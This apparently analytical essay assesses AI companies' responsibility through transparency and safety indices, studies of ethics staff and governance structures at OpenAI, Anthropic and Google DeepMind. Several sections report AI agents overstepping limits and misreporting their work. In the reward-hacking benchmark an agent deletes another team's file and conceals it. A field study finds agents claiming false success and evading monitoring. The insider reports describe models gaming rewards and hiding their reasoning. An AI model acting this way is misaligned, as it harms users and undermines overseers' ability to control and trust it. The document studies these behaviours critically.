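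The audit also can't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that tested its models before 2023 would get the same points as one that started because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done to meet it.

### Grades for transparency and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 37 out of 100 in the first edition in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

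Changes in method explain some of this rise and fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. In 2025 they rewrote the questions, added new companies, including xAI, which tied for last place, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. But some companies did disclose less. In 2025, for instance, AI21 Labs did not disclose the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, as it had in 2024.

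IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may insist on documentation before they buy, in which case the resulting sales cover the cost of transparency. Large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an especially good one.

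IBM had scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments, where OpenAI came first. Two of the same researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, worked on both projects, so the rankings differ largely because of what each project measured. In the transparency index, a company gets a point for disclosing how much energy it used to train its model, whether the amount was large or small. This is reasonable in a measure of transparency, but a high total does not show that a company behaves responsibly.

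The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Reviewers use 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The table shows the overall grades from July 2026 and winter 2025, and the July grades for two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers how companies prepare for AI that could threaten human survival.

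| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

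Every company scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety. Publishing a document is much easier than making a very powerful system safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A low grade for existential safety may therefore reflect the state of the science as well as a company's neglect.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An audit that checks only whether companies keep their current promises would miss these changes.

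Grades like these depend on the graders' opinions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that reviewers saw the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm. Someone who thinks democracies need military AI might raise a company's grade for the same decision. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and poor grades support its case. That doesn't make the grades wrong, but it is a reason to check the reasoning behind them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

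Nine companies are also far too few to show whether safety pays. With nine, a correlation between safety grades and profit would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13, the average in the general studies, researchers would need about 460 companies.

### How often AI agents cheat

Researchers can test companies' products instead of relying on their documents. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the test of success without properly doing the job, for example by tampering with the scoring system or doing something it has no permission to do.

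Gray Swan ran 20 models repeatedly on 25 ordinary tasks and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The table shows some of the results.

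| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so some neighbouring models could easily swap ranks if Gray Swan repeated the test. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to sampling error.

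These rates are weak evidence that OpenAI cares more about honest work than Google does. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon differ by 55 percentage points, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's best model do. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 per cent between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the company's values are unlikely to have changed that much between the two.

Skill may explain part of the difference. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes experiments in which three models played chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest option. A more capable model can do more tasks properly, so it may cheat less without being any more scrupulous.

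Skill is probably only part of the explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute tested earlier models on hacking tasks and found that all of them tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so cheating did not steadily decline as OpenAI released newer models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that, besides raw ability, training methods had a substantial influence on cheating, including methods meant to make models behave well.

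If training makes a difference, companies can reduce cheating by giving the problem priority. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a customer who pays an agent to fix software doesn't want it to delete a colleague's files. But NIST (2025), the American standards agency, points out that models that exploit a test's loopholes can score better than models that follow the intent of the instructions. A company that trains its model not to cheat could therefore fall in the rankings that customers read. Even so, a low rate in Gray Swan's test is better evidence of competence and attention than of willingness to give up profit.

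Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are tricks that manipulate users into acting against their own interests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on sycophancy and 30.7 per cent on dark patterns (lower is presumably better). These tests are more relevant to costly responsibility, because flattery and manipulation can keep customers coming back.

Companies also rank differently depending on the hazard tested, so these tests do not show a single level of responsibility for each company. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

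### Independence and preparation for the test

Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site critical of OpenAI, reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's models came first in the cheating test. Nothing suggests that Kolter influenced the result, but a laboratory without ties to OpenAI should check it.

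Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. Klyman, who helped lead the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague independently reviewed his work. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises an industry guideline on independence for overlooking evaluators' recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the guideline can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to a company's next model. That fear might lead an evaluator to soften a report even if the company never asked for it.

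Companies can prepare for a test once they know what it measures. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and they attributed much of the difference to effort. The index does some good if that effort produces useful information, but a company could gain ten points by answering ten more questions without changing its product.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Anthropic warns that some differences between models in its own tests may arise because researchers tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with at the time.

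Records of real use are harder for a company to prepare for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, so they may not represent most customers. If its customers consented, a developer could give outside researchers a random sample of their sessions, but it would have to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

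## Interviews and surveys of the people who do the work

An audit can show that a company broke a promise, but it rarely shows who decided to break it or why. Employees can often explain both, because they know whose approval a change needed, which objections managers listened to, and which ones nobody thought worth raising.

Interviews are a poor way to find out how often any of this happens. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who declined may have had better or worse experiences, so the interviews can't establish how often managers ignore ethics staff. Interviews also reveal little about the effect on users, because an employee who persuades a team to change a model seldom learns what harm the old version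 would have done.

### Three beliefs in Silicon Valley

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people from well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. Two were outspoken employees with no supervisory role, and the others were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their roles existed. The researchers found that three beliefs shaped the work, though outside critics were challenging all three.

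The first was meritocracy, the belief that success reflects ability, which implies that people who build successful products are also the best judges of the harm those products do. Companies gave engineers checklists and ethics training and trusted them to make good decisions. Engineers could dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic, and the industry could dismiss legislators who got technical details wrong. When something went wrong, a company could blame an individual engineer instead of its own procedures.

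One management consultant said that a company would have no problem with its AI if it had selected its data properly and checked for bias. This is an example of technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions. Those steps may be enough for some problems, but a bias check can show that a lending model treats men and women alike without showing that anyone should be selling those loans.

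Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market rewards the best products, and that a company can therefore do only as much good as the market allows. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". An executive worried that following rules that "kind of don't even exist" would put the company at a disadvantage, which is the problem each firm faces in the two-firm game. Others said that investors' demands often prevail over efforts to put ethics first, and that a company may start discussing ethics only once it is confident it will survive.

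Interviewees also described a conflict between ethics and executives' duty to maximise shareholder value. American boards have much more freedom than this implies, so the constraint was partly what Ulrich called a *Denkzwang*, one that exists only in people's thinking.

### How a moral concern becomes a business case

Ali and colleagues interviewed a man they call James, who had been an intern at a large company that depended on engagement. His team studied whether to "throttle" the platform, adding friction to make its AI products more responsible. The moral concern was that if the platform was contributing to harm in the real world, the company ought to slow it down. But to persuade the company, the team had to show that it would lose more money by not throttling than by throttling. James said he never saw evidence that concrete while he worked there.

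The business case leaves out any harm that doesn't cost the company money. In the single-firm test, James's team had to show that *r* + *l* was at least as large as *c*, as if *w*, the profit that owners are willing to forgo, were zero. Someone injured in a riot that began with a false post would count only if they sued or the publicity drove away users or advertisers.

A business case also requires more certainty about the harm than a moral argument would. Suppose throttling would cost $5 million, and the team sees a one-in-ten chance that it would prevent violence for which the company would otherwise pay $20 million. The expected saving is only $2 million, so the business case fails, but a one-in-ten chance of contributing to violence might still be a good moral reason to act. While the team looked for proof, the company kept doing whatever increased engagement.

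### Obstacles, personal risk and power

Later studies describe how these beliefs affect daily work. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) considered the main problem to be how companies organised the work. They interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, in jobs ranging from engineering to law and sales. Eleven did their responsible AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their companies acted only under pressure from the press or the law. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

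Most interviewees also said that no available measure captured the value of their work, which made it hard to get credit for it. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. A few organisations had begun to review their systems routinely. Rakova and colleagues recommend giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a project.

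For their 2022 fieldwork, Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed people who worked or had worked in responsible AI. The interviewees found product teams friendly but short of time, because managers had already set the launch date. Companies judged teams by revenue or user numbers, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. One interviewee, James, had three bosses in three months. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Of the six who replied, only one had.

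A company can therefore employ ethics staff without accepting the losses that come with following their advice. Much of the burden fell on the staff, who risked their careers by holding up a launch. One of them, whom the researchers call Dave, had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a product one day and saw nothing in place to protect him. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

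For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers about any ethical concern they had faced at work, whether or not it involved AI. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

Whether engineers raised a concern, and how the company responded, depended heavily on how much of the business the concern threatened. When one engineer reported a possible error in software for checking the safety of construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a mistake in the data. Another suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand and was told that nobody had asked for it. An engineer at a payday lender thought the whole business was wrong but saw no point in saying so, because that would in effect be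 asking the founders to close the company. Engineers who needed the salary, or whose right to stay in the country depended on the job, had less power to press their concerns.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, and they say their results can't show how common any concern is. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that developers have some authority to intervene in the systems they work on but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. The two findings are compatible because an engineer may be free to choose a fairer dataset and still have no say in whether the company sells the product.

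A more recent survey gives a rough idea of how common such unease is. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on research from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most also said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position.

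The margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about five percentage points. But regret can mean anything from mild embarrassment to serious guilt, and a developer may regret a project that no manager forced through. IT Brew says that developers face such dilemmas "increasingly", but a single survey can't establish a trend.

### Whether companies absorb their critics

Some scholars think that hiring ethics staff can make matters worse. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) argues that companies adopt their critics' language, choose reforms that cost them little, and use the resulting reputation to resist regulation. To show how companies reconcile ethics with business, he quotes a LinkedIn engineer who argued that bias is bad for business because it limits user growth. That argument gives companies a good reason to serve a large group of neglected customers but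 a weak reason to serve a group too small or too poor to affect growth, even though bias wrongs its members just as much.

Green's clearest case of absorption is a European Commission expert group on AI, where only four of the 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI should never cross, and he says industry representatives had them removed. Green also cites Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team together. He says Google fired them. The company had objected to a paper they wrote with others about the harms and limitations of large language models, which are central to its business.

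Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, found a similar pattern in seven public statements on ethical AI. The statements called for close scrutiny of how people design AI systems, but never for equal scrutiny of business decisions. Only the Toronto Declaration raised the possibility of not deploying a system, and it asked companies merely to "consider" this. Greene and colleagues also report that after researchers showed that face recognition worked badly on dark-skinned people, Microsoft promoted its efforts to make the technology more accurate for them. Some critics replied that Black communities, long a target of surveillance, would gain nothing from systems that identified them more reliably.

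Greene and colleagues studied documents, which can't show what the organisations went on to do. Green relies partly on the interviews in *Owning Ethics*, so the two works are not independent evidence for the same conclusion. The argument is also hard to refute, because a company that ignores its critics counts as resisting them and one that listens counts as absorbing them. Testing it requires a definition of a real concession, which could reasonably be a veto for ethics staff or a change that the company expects to lose money on. Axon, which makes police equipment, did not give its ethics board a veto.

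The usual defense of insiders who argue in business terms is that they do get products changed. Ali and colleagues interviewed a woman they call Kate, who rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She told them she was there to help make a better product, a goal she found everyone could support. Dave, another interviewee, often met teams who feared that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but he found that this didn't happen in practice. Others had shaped a product's direction when its team consulted them early enough. Ali and colleagues therefore reject the simple charge of ethics washing, though they found that success depended too much on personal relationships.

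Outsiders probably underestimate these successes. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so there is no public record when staff stop a harmful one. But none of the successes that Ali and colleagues describe clearly lowered a company's profit. Kate's approach suits a speech recogniser that fails on some accents, because fixing it is both fairer and better for sales. That approach would not have helped James, whose company's product was already working as intended.

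In the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Elettra Bietti looks for a middle ground between ethics washing and "ethics-bashing". A middle ground seems right, because companies' misuse of ethical language is a reason to distrust their statements but doesn't make moral argument useless, and the critics rely on moral argument themselves.

### Doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most serious recent concerns come from companies that build the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control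 in some tests.

The sources said that models trained by reinforcement learning get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and may bypass safety restrictions if that raises their score. They also said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it, which makes them harder to monitor. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

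Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

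These concerns go further than most in the earlier studies. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted product teams to adjust or delay a launch. Some people in the Axios report question whether their companies should be building such models at all, much as the engineer at the payday lender questioned his employer's whole business. The engineer thought it pointless to raise the matter, but the head of alignment research at Anthropic has said publicly that development is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

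Anonymity probably made the report possible, since named employees could lose their jobs. It also makes the report hard to assess. Readers can't tell how senior the sources are, or how many saw the tests themselves rather than hearing about them from colleagues. Worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist than others do, so two dozen sources can't show what most employees think. Some sources may also want to influence a decision their company hasn't made yet.

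The technical claims are easier to believe than the claim that executives will put profit first, because company leaders have described similar risks under their own names. The claim about executives is a prediction, and the employees making it may know their managers well or may just be reacting to a lost argument with them. The companies' replies are also hard to test, because both say they may slow down but neither says what would make it withhold a particular model.

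Keeping a model internal would reduce a company's sales without removing the danger that most worries these employees. The company could still use the model for its own research, and a model that staff can't control may do harm without ever reaching a customer. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

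## Legal forms meant to protect a mission

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that executives might choose profit over safety. Both companies have adopted legal forms meant to prevent this. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic also has a trust that elects directors, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company. All three describe their missions in very similar words, so comparing them gives some idea of what difference the legal form makes.

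### What directors may do for others

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can give up considerable profit to benefit users or neighbours, provided they say that stockholders will benefit in the end. They have the least freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

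If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its board would have had to balance the offer price against the interests of the people Twitter affected and the public benefit named in its charter. The board might then lawfully have refused the offer.

A PBC's board can also be more candid. It can safely write in its minutes that it is retraining a video recommender for the users' benefit and that this will cost 1.5 a year indefinitely.

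But Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. The same board could record that it had considered users' sleep and decided that the 1.5 mattered more. The law protects either decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the outcome, and chose something that someone of sound judgement could approve, a test that few business decisions would fail.

### Who can enforce the duty

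Only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance these interests. Users and workers cannot, even though the directors must consider their interests. In a private PBC, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed one, they must together own at least 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 therefore made it much easier to sue the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) puts the company's value in May at $965 billion, 2 per cent of which is $19.3 billion. Now about 24,100 shares are enough, worth about $2 million at the offering price of $83.

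Even so, stockholders hardly ever enforce the public side of the duty, partly because they have little reason to sue on the public's behalf. If a court made the company withdraw a product and the share price fell by 1 per cent, someone with a $2 million stake would lose $20,000, plus any legal fees. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from paying damages for honest failures of judgement. A stockholder who thinks the board has given up too much profit can sue under the same duty, and has a financial reason to do so.

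Other legal safeguards are also weak. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but Delaware does not require it to publish the report or measure itself against an outside standard. Since 2020, a company has been able to drop the form with board approval and a simple majority of stockholder votes, unless its charter requires more.

Bebchuk and Tallarita found that directors who were allowed to consider groups other than shareholders did little for those groups when selling a company. PBC directors have a duty to consider them, but with so little enforcement the difference may be small in practice. The few listed PBCs provide little evidence either way. According to Ortutay, they include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Veeva went public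 as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so investors will sometimes accept the form. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### Alphabet

Alphabet's directors have no duty to balance profit against a public purpose. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one.

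Alphabet may have as much practical freedom as a public benefit corporation to make responsible decisions that lower its profit. Its founders kept voting control, so outside investors can't remove the board for accepting lower profits. A company whose products depend on public trust can also usually justify the reduced profit as an investment in that trust.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. It needed far more money for computing power than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that.

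On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board used its legal control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

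An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the crisis was not simply a contest between mission and profit. It did show that a board with full legal control can lose that control when staff and investors object. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make engineers stay, and the company needed engineers to pursue either its mission or a profit.

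The employees' motives were probably mixed. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal endangered the sale. The board had also given them very little explanation, so they may have thought the decision was wrong.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a PBC. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

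An attorney general can hold OpenAI to its commitments without owning shares, and does not lose money if the company earns less. This gives the public some protection that ordinary PBC law does not.

The foundation's independence is less certain. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth depends on the company's value. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's 26 per cent stake would be worth $260 billion. A safety decision that lowered the company's value by 5 per cent would then cost the foundation $13 billion that it could have given to good causes.

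OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Normally, though, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee steps in. Aprill also points out that outsiders can't easily tell how well the arrangement works, because the company has to disclose so little.

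OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public but was still privately owned in mid-November 2026. A sale would require it to disclose more information. New shares would probably shrink the foundation's 26 per cent stake, but the foundation's power to choose directors doesn't depend on the size of that stake.

### Anthropic before its share offering

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it expected some of its decisions to have consequences that "reach far beyond Anthropic", as it wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and exists to let the trust elect directors.

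*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. By October 2026, the trust was electing four of seven, with one of those four seats empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26.0 billion for shares that generally carry no votes. Several of these companies supply the chips or computing power that Anthropic needs, but they generally can't use these shares to vote against a costly safety decision.

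The cover of Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against those of people it affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording gives the mission no priority over returns. The prospectus is more direct about control, warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, as quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

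### Who prevails if the trust and the founders disagree

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. This lets them outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters, even if the company issues more shares. The founders also own ordinary shares worth roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company's value and the same 50.1 per cent of the votes.

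The Class F votes don't apply to the directors the trust elects. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three directors alone, while the founders' majority lets them choose another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Summaries that give the trust four of the seven seats leave out this condition. If the trust could fill all four freely before the offering, it has since lost the power to choose a majority of the board without the founders' agreement.

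Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the founders disagree. If each side's three directors vote with their side, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

| Seventh director | Votes to stop the release | Votes to go ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | Release stopped |
| Agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release goes ahead |
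| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |

The trust can't replace the seventh director without the committee's consent, and the founders can't remove a director the trust elected, so each side has to accept the seventh director's decisions until that person leaves. The committee could then reject the trust's nominees and keep the seat empty. Before the offering, according to loops, the chief executive broke any tie. If that rule still applies, an empty seat would let Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the founders, decide tied votes.

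KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains how a founder came to sit on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts companies in which one holder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over its board, and it has used the exemption to give a seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and another founder. The trust's power to elect directors has therefore made it easier for the founders to limit whom the trust can elect.

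In practice, a disagreement might never reach a vote. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Its directors don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. The trustees can only replace directors who refuse, which takes time, while a release can happen in a day. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releases.

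The founders may also be able to override the trust completely. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can if employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry voting rights only on certain matters.

Employees could therefore be an important check on the founders. If the founders wanted to override the trust to release a model that many employees considered unsafe, the employees might refuse to cooperate. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported the chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees might likewise support the founders, especially if a delay would lower the value of their shares.

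The founders therefore have the stronger position for now, but the trust's power could outlast theirs. The Class F share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders, so a 70 to 30 vote for a proposal would stay 70 to 30.

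Much depends on who the trustees are. The current four are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

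OpenAI's foundation has more legal power than Anthropic's trustees because it can remove every director of the company, but many of the foundation's members sit on that board and it gains when the company does. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from the company's profits, but they cannot control most of the board without the founders' agreement.

### Lévesque's comparison

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The companies have similar missions but different structures, so if structure mattered much, they should behave differently. Lévesque finds that their conduct does not differ, and that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest".

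She attributes this to the cost of AI, since companies have to keep raising money to train and run their models, and investors want a return. OpenAI is her clearest case of a structure changing under this pressure. It went from a non-profit to a capped-profit company and then to a PBC, and each change made it easier to offer investors the return they wanted. Anthropic, according to a filing she cites, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

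Anthropic's loss was less than 4 per cent of its revenue, and it has since received about $117.6 billion from its share sales, before expenses. But its commitments for computing power are far larger, and it can meet them only if it keeps growing or raises more money. Lévesque's explanation therefore still applies to Anthropic, though more to its plans than to its survival.

The comparison covers only three companies, all competing for the same chips, staff and customers, so it is hard to tell the effects of a weak legal structure from those of strong competition. A PBC in a less competitive industry might behave quite differently. Her conclusion is also very broad, and even one real exception would show that mission sometimes prevails. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September are possible exceptions.

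Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company's PBC status "requires us to balance" shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public. It organises the company's work under five goals: solve the technical problems of AI safety, make safe practice universal and enforceable by law, strengthen democracy, expand prosperity, and share AI's benefits with everyone.

The goals don't directly answer Lévesque, because a company can work towards all five without giving up profit. For example, Anthropic could reasonably say that selling more of its models expands prosperity. The best reply to her would be a list of decisions that lowered the company's profit, with the amount and reason for each. Kreps also warns that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced they are helping humanity that they don't ask how to measure the benefit.

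### Founder control as protection from the market

Another reply to Lévesque is that founders with enough votes can protect a mission from investors. Hart and Zingales feared that a bidder who cared only about money could buy a responsible company and make it careless. Nobody can do that to Anthropic by buying ordinary shares, because those shares carry at most 49.9 per cent of the votes and don't elect the trust's directors. The founders can also accept a bad year without shareholders replacing them. According to KSL, Anthropic says in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

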